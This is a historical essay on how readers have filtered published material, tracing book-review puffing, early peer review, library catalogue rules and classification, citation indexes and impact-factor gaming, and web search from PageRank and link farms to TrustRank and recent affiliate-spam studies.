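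In 1830 Thomas Macaulay explained in the *Edinburgh Review* how puffing worked. A book's publisher often also published a periodical, which printed the first praise. Other periodicals where the publisher or the author's friends had influence then repeated it, and more praise filled the newspapers. A reader who met the same praise in five places might take it for five opinions, though one interested party had arranged it all.

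Macaulay's remedy was to go through the verses of a heavily puffed poet, Robert Montgomery, line by line to show how bad they were. The essay is still famous, but Montgomery's poems went on selling for decades. Charles Wentworth Dilke tried a more lasting remedy at the *Athenaeum*, a weekly he took over in 1830. He set out to make its reviews independent of publishers, and avoided literary company so that acquaintances could not ask him for favours. In 1831 he halved the price, and sales rose sharply. The paper then had many readers with a reason to pay for honest reviews, though they still had to take Dilke's independence on trust.

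### How refereeing began

Journals use refereeing, now usually called peer review, to have experts assess papers before publication. Many people believe that it began with the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665. Moxham and Fyfe (2017), in *The Royal Society and the prehistory of peer review, 1665-1965*, trace this belief largely to an influential 1971 article by Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton, which discussed the early Royal Society and then skipped to the twentieth century.

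The belief has some basis, since in March 1665 the Society's Council ordered its members to look over the *Transactions* before licensing it. But licensing was part of state censorship, which was meant to catch sedition and heresy. The Council's scrutiny was usually casual, and Moxham and Fyfe found no clear case of it rejecting a contribution. Oldenburg could not turn much away either, because he had to work hard to find enough to print.

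John Hill, a botanist, apothecary and actor who had failed to become a fellow of the Royal Society, brought about the first big change. In 1751 he published *A Review of the Works of the Royal Society*, which mocked weak papers from as far back as 1665. One described how hunters in Ceylon caught waterfowl by wading up to their necks with clay pots over their heads and pulling the birds under by their feet. Hill solemnly proposed increasingly silly improvements to the method. He had an obvious grudge, but anyone could look up the papers he quoted.

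The Society had always said that the *Transactions* was its secretaries' private business, but few people believed it. In January 1752 it took over the journal's finances and had a committee choose the papers. Its members read abstracts and voted by secret ballot, without discussion, so nobody could blame a particular editor for a bad choice. The committee was not strict, and around 1800 it printed about 65% of the papers read at meetings, although fellows had already kept out obvious nonsense such as perpetual motion machines. From 1752 until 1957 the Society also printed a notice in every part of the journal that it did not answer for "the certainty of the facts".

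By 1830 the physician Augustus Bozzi Granville, a fellow, was complaining that science had become too specialised for a committee of 21 to judge every paper. In 1832 the Society began to require written reports from members with relevant knowledge. At first two referees were supposed to agree on a joint report, and the Society published the favourable ones. But referees disagreed, and the effort spent on a joint report was wasted if the paper turned out to be mediocre. Within a year the Society let them report separately and in confidence. By the 1850s the *Transactions* published only about 30% of submitted papers.

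Referees also turned away good work. In 1845 they rejected a paper by John Waterston that anticipated James Clerk Maxwell's work on how the motion of molecules explains the behaviour of gases. The paper stayed in the Society's archive until the physicist Lord Rayleigh had it published in 1892. Rayleigh thought that learned societies naturally hesitated to print anything of uncertain value and so were a poor outlet for speculative work by unknown authors.

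Refereeing remained mainly a practice of learned societies until the later twentieth century, when it became general. Before then, most independent journals relied on their editors, who could decide faster and had no institution's reputation to protect. *Nature* made refereeing standard only in 1973, when a new editor, David Davies, wanted to protect the journal from accusations of cronyism. The term "peer review" was then only a few years old.

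## Catalogue rules, abstracts and the world card index, 1830–1934

Reviewers and referees judge works one at a time, but a reader in a large library also has to find out which works it holds. One person can catalogue a small library without written rules, because that person's habits keep the entries consistent. Wheatley explains in *How to Catalogue a Library* (1889) that several assistants sharing the work need written directions. The Earl of Ellesmere, for example, published under the names Gower, Egerton and Ellesmere. Assistants who copied the name from each title page would list his books in three places, and a reader who found one group would have no reason to look for the others.

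### Panizzi's ninety-one rules

Antonio Panizzi, an Italian political exile, became Keeper of Printed Books at the British Museum, which then held the national library, in 1837. Its cataloguers had only 16 rules. Panizzi and four colleagues each drafted a new set, compared them, and settled their disagreements by vote. In March 1839 he brought 73 rules to the Museum's trustees. Neri (2023), in *73 vs 91 Rules*, quotes his account of how the trustees went through the draft rule by rule while he pencilled their changes on his copy. Most of the extra rules in the final 91 cover kinds of publication that the draft had left for later, such as Bibles and almanacs.

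The Museum printed the rules in 1841, and *A Comparison of Panizzi's 91 Rules and the AACR of 1967* (Lehnus, 1972) reproduces them. Under rule 2, a book goes under its author's surname if the name appears anywhere in it. Under rule 11, authors who change their names stay under the first one they published under, so all of Ellesmere's books belong under Gower. Rule 54 allows only one full entry for each work, with cross-references from other places where readers might look.

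Books without an author's name were much harder. Rules 33 to 38 give the cataloguer a series of headings to try in order:

1. A person named in the title, if the book is about or addressed to that person.
2. A society, party or other body named in the title.
3. A country, town or other place named in the title.
4. The editor or translator.
5. The first noun in the title.

John Holland left his name off *The History and Description of Fossil Fuel*, whose full title also refers to collieries and the coal trade of Great Britain. Because the title mentions a country but no person or society, the book was catalogued under "Great Britain". A reader called Tomlinson complained that he had looked under "Coal", "Collieries" and "Fuel" without finding it. A cataloguer who knew who wrote the book would add a cross-reference from "Holland", but that only helped readers who also knew he was the author.

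Panizzi hadn't wanted this system, but the trustees overruled him. He had proposed entering anonymous books under the first word of the title, ignoring articles and prepositions, which would have put Holland's book under "History". Nobody interested in coal would have looked there either, but anyone with the exact title could have found the book, and every assistant would have chosen the same heading. Panizzi intended a separate subject index for readers who didn't have the exact title. The Anglo-American rules of 1967, which Lehnus compares with Panizzi's, eventually adopted title entry for works of unknown authorship.

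Cross-references could also send readers in circles. Wheatley found that a reader who looked up the *Seven Champions of Christendom* under "Champions" was sent to "Seven Champions", then to "Christendom", then back to "Seven Champions".

### The dispute before the Royal Commission

A Royal Commission took evidence on the Museum between 1847 and 1849, and the catalogue was one of the main grievances. History of Information notes that the antiquary Sir Nicholas Harris Nicolas had already published an attack on the time and effort going into the catalogue. The historian Thomas Carlyle told the commissioners that readers needed a legible list of the library's books, which should be simple to draw up. He also resented having to look up a book's shelf number before he could have it. An attendant had once sent him away to consult the catalogue when he asked for a volume of Civil War pamphlets by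 its number in a collection he knew the Museum had.

Scientists complained instead about the lack of a subject catalogue. MacNeil's *Catalogues and the Collecting and Ordering of Knowledge (II)* follows the long campaign for one. Edward Edwards, a historian of libraries, argued that someone studying a subject wants to know what people have written on it, which a list of authors cannot show. The anatomist Richard Owen told the Commission that the lack of a subject catalogue was holding back natural history.

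Readers also complained of delay. In November 1850 The Spectator reprinted evidence from a witness who understood that new books took three years to reach readers, although he admitted he knew this only secondhand. Edwards too thought the delay unnecessary, and blamed a backlog in the catalogue.

Panizzi had rejected subject catalogues long before these hearings. In 1836 he told a parliamentary committee that he had never heard of two people agreeing on a plan for one, and that the sciences changed so fast that librarians would have to reclassify their books every day. He also told the committee that he wanted a poor student to have the same access to books as the richest man in the country. But he thought it unreasonable to inconvenience readers who knew what they wanted for the sake of those who didn't. He later defended long entries to the Commission on the grounds that a reader who knows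 a work cannot be expected to know how its editions differ.

John Payne Collier, a Shakespeare scholar, favoured short entries and brought 25 he had written in an hour from books in his own library. John Winter Jones, one of Panizzi's staff, found 13 kinds of fault in them and an average of more than two faults per entry. He calculated that, at that rate, a catalogue of 600,000 works would contain about 1.3 million faults.

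The total means little, since Jones had helped to write the rules and counted some departures from them as faults. For instance, Collier had put an anonymous book under its supposed author, which many readers would have preferred. But he had also left out authors' first names and edition numbers, which in a large catalogue would make it hard to tell one Smith from another, or a corrected edition from the faulty one it replaced.

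The Commission sided with Panizzi in 1850, but the critics were right that readers wanted to search by subject. When the Museum issued a subject index to its recent books in 1886, requests for books rose immediately.

### From the letter A to the supplement

Panizzi wanted to finish the whole catalogue before printing any of it. The trustees were in a hurry, so in 1841 he had to publish a volume for the letter A. No others followed. John Parry, who had helped to draft the rules, told the Commission that the Museum would have to scrap that volume too, because cataloguing the rest of the library would turn up thousands more works that belonged under A.

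The staff continued the catalogue by hand, and readers had to come to the reading room to use it. By 1875 it filled 2,000 volumes. Richard Garnett, who supervised the room, expected it to reach 9,000, three times as many as the room could hold, as the staff merged in other lists and split volumes that had become too thick. He therefore argued for printing the catalogue to save space.

History of Information's *Publication of the First Complete Catalogue of the British Museum Library* dates the main printed catalogue to 1881–1900, in 393 parts, and its supplement to 1900–1905, in another 44. The library kept buying books during the printing, and the British Museum says the supplement listed those added between 1882 and 1899 that were too late for their place in the main catalogue. The supplement was finished 64 years after the volume for A and 26 years after Panizzi's death.

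Some of the delay came from political disputes and the trustees' false start, but careful entries also take a long time to write, and the collection grows in the meantime. The politician John Wilson Croker told the Commission that the difficulty of cataloguing a library grows faster than the library does. He had a point, because each new book has to be distinguishable from all those already there.

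### Cutter's objects and Dewey's numbers

Charles Cutter, librarian of the Boston Athenaeum, began his *Rules for a Printed Dictionary Catalogue* (1876) with what a catalogue was for. He gave it three objects:

- to let people find a book if they know its author, title or subject
- to show what the library has by a given author, on a given subject or in a given kind of literature
- to help people choose a book, by its edition or its character.

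Cutter's dictionary catalogue put authors, titles and subjects in a single alphabetical sequence. Holland's book could appear under both "Holland" and "Coal", so Tomlinson would have found it at the first attempt. However, the library had to make several entries for each book, and the cataloguer had to choose the subject words well.

Cutter also knew that a printed catalogue was out of date before it came out, and that each supplement gave readers another place to look. He thought the average person would give up after four. American libraries increasingly put their entries on cards in drawers, where a new entry could go in its proper place. But Wheatley could "scarcely imagine anything more maddening" than looking things up on cards, because readers saw only one title at a time and could not take the catalogue home.

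But cards made it easier for libraries to share the work of cataloguing. Hundreds of librarians were writing entries for the same books. In 1850 Charles Jewett of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington had proposed keeping a printing plate for every title, so that any library could assemble its catalogue from the shared stock. His scheme failed, but in 1901 the Library of Congress began selling printed cards to other libraries, which only had to file them.

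Melvil Dewey, who worked in the library of Amherst College in Massachusetts, published his decimal classification in the same year as Cutter's rules. It divides knowledge into ten classes, each class into ten divisions, and each division into ten sections. In the number 597, the 5 stands for natural science, the 9 for zoology, and the 7 for fishes. Digits after a decimal point mark narrower topics, so a library can add a subject without renumbering the rest. Libraries could also write the numbers on their books and shelve the books by subject. Earlier shelf numbers had usually tied a book to a particular shelf.

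Panizzi would have said that nobody would agree on the classes. Many librarians did disagree with Dewey's, but they adopted them because sharing a scheme was more useful than having a perfect one. The harder problem was that a book can stand in only one place. Holland's book, for example, touched on geology (550), mining (622) and commerce (380).

### Indexes and abstracts for periodicals

Library catalogues usually listed a journal once, however many articles it contained. In 1848 William Frederick Poole, a Yale student who looked after a student society's library, published an index to the articles in its magazines. After an enlarged edition in 1853, the job became too big for him. In 1876 he persuaded other librarians to share it, and about fifty libraries in America and Britain each indexed some periodicals without payment. The 1882 edition covered 232 periodicals. Poole knew that work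 shared among many people could go wrong, and he warned, in a passage Wheatley quotes, that a beginner at cataloguing would find that "much of his work is useless, and scarcely any of it correct".

*Poole's Index* arranged articles by subject but mostly took the subject words from their titles, so articles on one topic could end up under several headings. Citation indexing was later meant to fix this weakness of subject headings. Entries gave a volume and page but no year, so readers had to work out the date from a separate table.

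John Shaw Billings, who ran the library of the US Army's Surgeon General, produced two guides to medical literature. The government-funded *Index-Catalogue* listed books and journal articles. Its first volume appeared in 1880 and nine large volumes were out when Wheatley wrote in 1889, but the first series did not reach the end of the alphabet until 1895. Doctors who needed recent work could not wait that long, so from 1879 Billings and his colleague Robert Fletcher also edited *Index Medicus*, a monthly list of new medical publications arranged by subject.

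*Index Medicus* depended on subscriptions, and it closed in 1899 because too few doctors would pay for one. Doctors still needed an index, but a French replacement, *Bibliographia Medica*, also ran short of money and lasted only until 1902. In 1903 the Carnegie Institution of Washington, endowed by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, began paying to revive *Index Medicus*.

An index entry leads to an article, while an abstract also summarises it, which can save the reader from having to obtain the article. Abstracts cost more to produce because somebody has to understand the article and often translate it. The *Pharmaceutisches Central-Blatt*, launched in Leipzig in 1830, summarised new work in pharmacy and chemistry. A commercial publisher owned it until 1897, when the German Chemical Society took it over.

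The American Chemical Society started *Chemical Abstracts* in 1907, partly because American chemists thought European abstractors neglected their work. It published nearly 12,000 abstracts in its first year and more than 50,000 a year by the early 1930s. A small editorial office, based at Ohio State University from 1909, sent papers to chemists who wrote the abstracts for little or no pay. The society covered most of the cost from its members' dues, which worked better than relying on subscribers alone because even members who seldom opened the journal contributed.

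### A card for everything

Paul Otlet and Henri La Fontaine, two Brussels lawyers, wanted a single index to the publications of all times and places. Gessner had tried to list the learned books of his day in one work, but they meant to include articles too and to keep adding entries indefinitely. They founded the International Institute of Bibliography in 1895, with support from the Belgian government. *Mundaneum* (Rayward, 2010) recounts that La Fontaine, also a peace campaigner, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1913.

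Paul Otlet and Henri La Fontaine's Universal Bibliographic Repertory was a set of card files, some arranged by author and others by subject. For the subject files, they extended Dewey's scheme into the Universal Decimal Classification. Dewey had given each subject a number, and they used punctuation to join numbers so that they could combine subjects. Rayward (1975), in *The Universe of Information*, traces how they and their collaborators built up the classification.

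One of their early examples, 597(281:44), stands for fish in French lakes. It begins with Dewey's 597 for fish. The brackets show that a place follows. Place numbers starting with 2 indicate physical features, and 281 means lakes. The colon links this to 44, for France. In the same way, 368.42 is health insurance and 616.12 is heart disease, so 368.42:616.12 is health insurance against heart disease. Later versions also had signs for periods and languages. A classifier could describe a very specific topic without waiting for someone in Brussels to create a number for it, and readers could understand the number whatever language they spoke.

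Victor Carus, a zoologist who worked on the tables, warned that the numbers should record only what a publication was about, not its scientific results. Otlet largely ignored him and hoped the numbers would become a universal language for every shade of analysis.

The card index had 400,000 entries by the end of 1895, according to History of Information's *The Répertoire Bibliographique Universel, an Analog Search Engine*. Rayward gives totals of 1.5 million in 1897, nearly 6.3 million by July 1903 and almost 9 million in 1912. Some sources put the peak at a little over 15 million, while History of Information puts it at 16 or 18 million. These totals count cards, and one book could have several, so the number of works was considerably smaller.

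The index grew so fast because the staff rarely looked at the publications themselves. They cut up printed catalogues and bibliographies, pasted the entries on cards and added numbers. Gessner had used the same scissors-and-paste method on a far smaller scale. To make extra cards for the same entry, the staff usually needed another printed copy or a typist.

From 1896 people could send questions by post and pay for copies of the relevant cards. Only 21 requests came in that year, but by 1912 there were more than 1,500 a year, on subjects from the coagulation of the blood to the boomerang. For each one a member of staff searched the drawers, took out the cards, typed copies and put the originals back. If a search turned up more than 50 cards, the office checked that the customer wanted them all.

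Fees from the service could never have paid for the index. In 1912 the staff copied a little over 10,000 cards, which would have brought in about 500 francs at 5 centimes each, the usual price in a note of 1902. The institute's deficit in 1902 was more than 22,000 francs, as La Fontaine told the physiologist Charles Richet when refusing to help *Bibliographia Medica*.

Otlet had also promised copies of the whole index to major centres of learning around the world. The largest order came in 1911 from the National Library in Rio de Janeiro, which agreed to pay 15,000 francs for 600,000 cards. By the end of 1913 it had received 351,697. The office could not supply the rest because many of the bibliographies it needed to cut up were out of print.

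### Why it ended

In 1920 the index and Otlet's other collections moved into a wing of the Palais du Cinquantenaire, a government building in Brussels. The government removed them in 1924 to make room for a rubber fair. They later returned, but in 1934 the government withdrew its support and closed the rooms, and work on the index stopped. Otlet and La Fontaine had no other backer on that scale and no large membership whose dues could fund the work.

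The index stopped in 1934 because it lost its money and rooms, but it had been falling short of its purpose for decades. In 1903 the office had 1.54 million subject cards under the full classification and another 942,000 under a shorter version, used while the full tables were incomplete. It intended to reclassify the second set but never did, so anyone who searched only the full version missed 38% of the subject cards.

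The combined numbers were less useful in practice than in theory. A doctor who looked under 616.12, the number for heart disease, would miss the card for 368.42:616.12 unless someone had filed a second copy there. Copying was so laborious that the staff often skipped it. In 1897 the founders offered a prize of 500 francs for a cheap way to print 50 to 100 copies of a card, without success.

More money would have paid for more typists and let the office finish the reclassification, but most cards would still have come from bibliographies that large libraries could buy for themselves, and classifiers would often still have had only a title to go on. Rayward concludes that the office was "not equipped financially or technically" for what it advertised, and suggests that many of Otlet's wider plans failed mainly because nobody had yet invented the computer. A computer would have solved the copying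 problem, but a classifier who had seen only the title still would not have known what was in the article.

Part of the collection survives in a museum in Mons, but the Universal Decimal Classification is still in use, particularly in specialist libraries. Librarians could apply it to their own books without any cards from Brussels.

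## Citation indexes and web search, 1955–2026

Otlet's classifiers often had to judge an article by its title, but an author who cites an article has usually read at least part of it and thought it worth mentioning. Citation indexes collect these citations, and search engines collect links between web pages, so that readers can use other authors' judgement as a filter. Nobody has to pay the authors, who cite and link for their own reasons, though some change their habits once they know their citations and links are being counted.

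### Shepard's Citations and Garfield's proposal

American lawyers had a citation index long before scientists did. Courts must follow their own earlier decisions and those of higher courts, so a lawyer who relies on an old case has to know whether a later court has overruled it. In 1873 Frank Shepard's firm began publishing lists that showed this. Weinstock (1971), in *Citation Indexes*, gives a sample entry for an invented case, 101 Mass. 210 (volume 101, page 210 of the Massachusetts reports). The entry lists seven later cases and an article from the *Harvard Law Review*. An "a" beside one of the cases means that the court affirmed the original decision, a "q" means that another court questioned it, and an "o" means that a third overruled it.

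In the early 1950s Eugene Garfield was working on a Johns Hopkins University project on indexes to medical literature. William Adair, a former vice-president of Shepard's firm, read about the project in a Colorado newspaper and wrote to suggest trying the lawyers' method. *Citation Indexes for Science* (Garfield, 1955) proposed using it for scientific journals. Garfield mainly wanted to stop scientists from unknowingly citing fraudulent, incomplete or obsolete data. A note criticising a paper may be forgotten while people keep coming across the paper itself. Garfield thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to hunt for such notes, but reasonable to expect them to check everything that had cited a paper if they could look up a list.

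A citation index also lets readers search without relying on subject headings. Weinstock's example is a 1963 paper on seasonal variations in births, which *Index Medicus* filed under "Periodicity", where hardly anyone interested in the subject would have looked. A reader who knows one older paper on seasonal births can look it up in a citation index and see who has cited it since. Garfield described citing authors as "an army of indexers". An author who cites a forty-year-old paper also translates its terminology for today's readers.

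Garfield tested the idea on a famous 1946 paper by Hans Selye about how the body adapts to stress. He checked the references of more than 500 articles in one journal over the next five years and found 23 that cited Selye. They covered subjects as different as gout, bronchial asthma and spinal injuries. The main medical index of the time included all 23 but listed none of them under "Adaptation". The trial also showed a weakness in the idea, since several of the articles listed Selye in their references but never mentioned him in the text. Weinstock lists fifteen reasons for citing a work, from paying homage to pioneers to disputing a rival's claim to have been first.

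Garfield had no money to build the index until the geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote in 1958 to ask what had become of the idea and suggested applying for a government grant. The first *Science Citation Index*, published in 1963, covered 613 journals and contained 1.4 million citations in five volumes. The index for 1969 had 4 million in eleven volumes. University libraries paid for it. Its staff punched a card for every reference in every article, which took care but no knowledge of the science. Subject indexes, by contrast, depended on scarce experts and could run six months to several years late.

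Clerks without scientific training could not add letters like Shepard's, so the *Science Citation Index* had codes to show whether a citing item was an article, an abstract or an editorial, but none to show whether it supported or attacked the cited paper. This hardly mattered to readers who looked up the citing articles, as Garfield intended, but it mattered a good deal once people started counting citations without reading them.

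### Citation counts as targets

Garfield suggested in 1955 that citation counts could help historians measure a paper's influence, which he called its "impact factor". His company later used the same name for a measure of journals. A journal's impact factor for 2010 is the number of citations in 2010 to anything it published in 2008 and 2009, divided by the number of articles it published in those two years. Librarians found this useful for choosing subscriptions. Universities and funders then began to use it to judge researchers, so authors wanted to publish in journals with high impact factors, and editors had a strong reason to raise their own journals' impact factors.

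One easy way to raise a journal's impact factor is a citation ring, in which a group of authors or journals cite each other to increase their citation counts. In 2010 the journal *Medical Science Monitor* published a review article with 490 references, of which 445 were to articles in another journal, *Cell Transplantation*. All 445 were to articles from 2008 or 2009, the only years that counted toward the 2010 impact factor. Of the other 45 references, 44 were to recent articles in *Medical Science Monitor* itself. Phil Davis, who studies academic publishing, exposed the pattern in 2012 and noted that three of the review's four authors sat on the editorial board of *Cell Transplantation*. For a journal with 200 articles in the two-year window, 445 additional citations would raise the impact factor by 2.2, which in many fields is more than a typical journal's entire impact factor.

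That ring was easy to spot because it was crude. Thomson Reuters, which then owned the index, withheld impact factors from journals with suspicious citation patterns, but it could only do this after the fact. A ring that spreads its citations over dozens of articles is harder to spot because it looks much like a group of specialists who read each other's work.

The index also didn't end uncritical citation. Journals retract papers they no longer stand behind, usually because of fraud or serious error. In a 2021 study, Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined about 13,000 passages in biomedical papers that cited a work after its retraction. Only about 5% acknowledged the retraction. Some of the citing papers were probably finished before the retraction appeared, but that can't explain most of the omissions. Garfield had assumed that scholars would check a paper's later history if they could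 do so quickly. They can now do it in seconds, but most evidently don't. Many copy references from earlier articles or from their own files, and a saved copy of a paper doesn't show that the journal has since retracted it.

### Cranfield and the measurement of search

Until the late 1950s, arguments about indexing rested mostly on opinion, as they had when Panizzi faced the Royal Commission. Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, then tested the rival methods against each other. For his first experiment, his staff indexed 18,000 documents on aeronautics in four ways, including Otlet and La Fontaine's Universal Decimal Classification. They then put 1,200 questions to each index. Each question came from a particular document, and a search succeeded if it found that document. The four methods succeeded between 74% and 82% of the time, a much smaller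 difference than their supporters had expected.

Critics objected that real readers don't take their questions from a document they already know is in the collection. So for the second experiment, in the 1960s, Cleverdon wrote to authors of recent papers and asked what question had led to their research and how useful each work they had cited was for answering it. Like Garfield, he was using authors' references as a record of expert judgement. Students searched the rest of the collection for other relevant papers, and the authors judged those as well. This gave Cleverdon 1,400 papers, more than 200 questions and a list of the relevant papers for each question, so he could calculate precision and recall for any indexing method.

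He tried 33 of them. To his surprise, the best ones used single words taken from the papers and performed better than controlled vocabularies of subject terms. The collection was small and covered one technical field, where authors mostly use the same words for the same things, so the result did not prove that subject headings were useless. But it made full-text searching by computer look much more promising. Researchers still test search software on the Cranfield plan, with fixed sets of documents and questions, and human judgements of relevance.

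The plan assumes that nobody writes or changes documents to rank higher in searches. None of the aeronautical engineers whose papers Cleverdon searched had written them for that purpose.

### From web directories to crawlers

The first popular guides to the World Wide Web were directories, which worked like subject catalogues. Jerry Yang and David Filo, students at Stanford University, started Yahoo! in 1994 as a list of sites they liked, and later hired editors to sort sites into categories. The Open Directory, which began in 1998, relied on volunteers, much as Poole had relied on librarians for his index to periodicals. In the same year Brin and Page wrote in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* that such lists covered popular topics well but were expensive, subjective, slow to improve and unable to cover every obscure subject.

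The alternative was a crawler, a program that downloads a page, follows its links to other pages, downloads those, and so on. The search engine then builds a concordance of these pages, as the friars of Saint-Jacques had done for the Bible. In 1994 an early search engine called the World Wide Web Worm covered 110,000 pages and documents, and by November 1997 the operator of the largest search engine claimed 100 million. Google, the prototype that Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page built at Stanford, downloaded 26 million pages in about nine days. It recorded each word's position, its approximate type size and whether it was capitalized.

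Indexing millions of pages did not make these engines good, because people would look at the first few dozen results at most. Some engines ranked pages by how closely their words matched the query, which favoured very short pages. Brin and Page saw one return a page with a picture of the president and a three-word insult for the query "Bill Clinton". In November 1997, only one of the top four commercial engines appeared in its own first ten results when somebody searched for its name.

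Site owners also cheated by filling pages with popular search words, often in the same colour as the background so that visitors would not see them. A search engine that judges pages only by their own words has no independent check on what site owners write. Brin and Page looked for evidence that site owners did not control, and found it in the links that other people had made.

### How PageRank works

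PageRank treats a link as a citation, with two refinements. A link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself has a high score, and for less if that page links to many others. Brin and Page gave this formula:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d · Σ PR(T)/C(T)

- PR(A) is the score of page A.
- T is any page that links to A, and Σ means adding up the results for all such pages.
- PR(T) is the score of the linking page.
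- C(T) is the number of links that go out from it.
- d is the damping factor, a number between 0 and 1 that Brin and Page usually set to 0.85.

Because A's score depends on the scores of other pages, which may depend on A's, a computer starts by giving every page a provisional score. It then applies the formula to all the pages and repeats the calculation with the new scores until they barely change. This took a few hours for 26 million pages on an ordinary workstation of the time.

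Brin and Page explained the result with an imaginary person who surfs the web at random. With probability d, this person follows one of the links on the current page. Otherwise the surfer gets bored and jumps to a page picked at random. A page's score reflects how often the surfer would land on it. (Their text accidentally makes d the chance of getting bored. It also says that all the scores add up to one, but with the formula as printed they average one, provided that every page has a link to somewhere.)

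Google also used the words of links to judge what a page was about. If many people link to a page with the words "train timetable", it is probably a train timetable, even if those words appear nowhere on it. Each link is a short description by someone other than the page's author, so the people who make links serve as Garfield's army of indexers. The method also worked for images and other files that contained no text. Pranksters exploited it in 2003, when enough of them linked to George W. Bush's official biography with the words "miserable failure" to make it Google's first result for that phrase.

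Brin and Page reported that Google gave better results than the commercial search engines, based on their own experience rather than a Cranfield-style test. They invited readers to try it. Millions did, and Google became the dominant search engine within a few years. The directories gradually lost their readers. Yahoo! closed its directory in 2014, and the Open Directory shut down in 2017.

### Link farms

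PageRank gives every page a score of at least 1 − d, or 0.15, even if nobody links to it. Somebody who can create pages for almost nothing can therefore raise one page's score by linking many new pages to it. A group of pages made for this purpose is called a link farm.

Suppose a site owner sets up 100 pages that nobody else links to, each with a single link to a target page. Each of the 100 pages has a score of 0.15 and passes on 85% of it, or 0.1275. The target receives 12.75 from them and has 0.15 of its own, for a total score of 12.9.

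The target can do better by linking back to all 100 pages. If its score is x, it gives each farm page 0.85x/100, so each has a score of 0.15 + 0.0085x. The farm pages pass 85% of this back to the target, so x = 0.15 + 85 × (0.15 + 0.0085x). This simplifies to x = 12.9 + 0.7225x, so x is about 46.5.

| Arrangement | Target's score | Score of each farm page |
|---|---|---|
| No links | 0.15 | 0.15 |
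| 100 pages link to the target | 12.9 | 0.15 |
| The target also links back to all of them | 46.5 | 0.55 |

Without the links back, the target would be a dead end and its score would add nothing more to the farm. An honest page would need about 545 links to reach the same score of 46.5, if each came from a page with an average score of 1 and ten outgoing links, which passes on 0.085 through each. The owner can also add pages to the farm without limit, and each one raises the target's score by another 0.46.

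In Spence's signalling model, a link had been a costly signal because good pages earned links more easily than bad ones. Link farms removed most of that difference. Search companies employed people to find farms and delete them from the index. Some were obvious, such as thousands of addresses with names like "buy-nikon-lens-case" that all led to the same computer. Others were harder to judge, because a cluster of sites that repeatedly link to each other may be a farm or a set of local history societies.

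### TrustRank

Brin and Page had mentioned a possible defence, in which the bored surfer always jumps to one of a few chosen pages instead of a random page. They thought this could make it nearly impossible to mislead the system deliberately. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, worked out how to choose the pages and tested the method on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had crawled.

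TrustRank relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to spam, although spammers often link to good pages to make their own look respectable. An expert picks a small set of trustworthy seed sites, which share the entire starting score. The score then spreads along links, as in PageRank. Each site divides the score it passes on equally among its links, because people who link to hundreds of sites tend to choose them less carefully. Some of the score is lost at each step, because a site several links away from a seed is less certain to be good.

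This stops the link farm from generating score by itself. The 100 pages in the example no longer have 0.15 each to pass on, so they add nothing to the target's score, with or without links back. A farm can still benefit if a trusted site links to it. If the target links back to the farm's pages, it ends up with 3.6 times whatever trust comes in from outside, because it gets 72% of its own score back in every round.

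Spammers therefore try to get such links by posting them on the message boards of respectable sites, or by setting up what Gyöngyi and colleagues call a honey pot, which offers something useful, such as a copy of a software manual, but also contains hidden links to the spam. In the paper's example of a seven-page web, one good page links to a bad one by mistake. The bad page scores 0.13, slightly more than a good page with 0.12, while another good page scores 0 because nobody links to it.

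Gyöngyi and colleagues wanted seed sites from which trust would reach much of the web, so they ranked all the sites by how many others could be reached through their links. The top of this list was full of spammers who had copied the entire Open Directory to their own sites. To remove them quickly, the researchers took the first 25,000 sites and dropped every one that was not listed in a major web directory, which left about 7,900. Crawlers were replacing the human editors who compiled these directories, but the editors' choices worked well as a spam filter. Gyöngyi then checked the first 1,250 remaining sites by hand and accepted only 178, all run by an identifiable body such as a university, a government office or a company.

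For the test, the researchers sorted all sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score. They drew 50 sites from each group and classified them by hand. Of the 748 usable sites, 135 were spam. Spam made up almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest group and half of those in the ninth and tenth. When the researchers sorted the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five groups contained virtually no spam.

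TrustRank helped much less among lower-ranked sites. Keeping only its top ten groups would have raised the share of good sites in the sample from 82% to 86%, but lost 45% of the good ones. More than 13 million sites, 43% of the total, had no links from other sites, so they got no trust and the method could not separate the good ones from the bad. Gyöngyi and colleagues did not think this mattered much, because such sites rank low in any case. It matters more to someone who has just published the best page on a rare disease, which no one has linked to yet.

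The checking took weeks, even though it covered only a few thousand sites. No expert had time to spare, so Gyöngyi did it all himself after learning the work by watching experts at a search company. He could not classify 43 of the sample sites, most of them East Asian, because he had no English translation. A seed list inherits such limits, and the trust that spreads from it will favour sites the checker can read and institutions the checker has heard of.

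### Search spam since 2022

Search engines now combine links with many other clues, and the methods of gaming them have multiplied too. Adapting pages to rank higher is called search engine optimisation, or SEO. Some of it is harmless, such as giving a page a clear title. Product reviews attract a lot of the harmful kind, because many contain affiliate links, which pay the site a commission if the reader clicks through and buys something. The site earns this commission even if nobody has tested the product.

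In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tracked 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" for about a year, until September 2023. Roughly every two weeks, they collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a simple research engine that mostly matches words and that nobody has a reason to manipulate. They also sorted the most frequent sites into types such as magazines, shops and spam.

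| | Result pages with affiliate links | Frequent sites classed as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |

In the large collection of web pages that ChatNoir searches, only about 2% of pages had affiliate links. Some of the difference between the collection and the search results is innocent, since people who search for the best headphones want reviews, and reviewers, including good ones, often use such links. But within the top 20 results, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average and more repetitive vocabulary. Some of the worst spam came from the former addresses of real sites, which spammers had probably bought or hijacked for their reputation.

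Google adjusted its ranking several times during the year. After each major adjustment, many spam sites vanished from the results, and new ones gradually took their place. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that search engines and spammers were in a constant struggle that neither was clearly winning. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the beginning, and between February and August 2023 Bing cut affiliate links by almost 70% on its pages that had the most of them. But the text in the results became more repetitive on all the engines. The title's question remains open, because a year of product searches cannot show whether Google was better in 2012, or how it handles questions about medicine or history.

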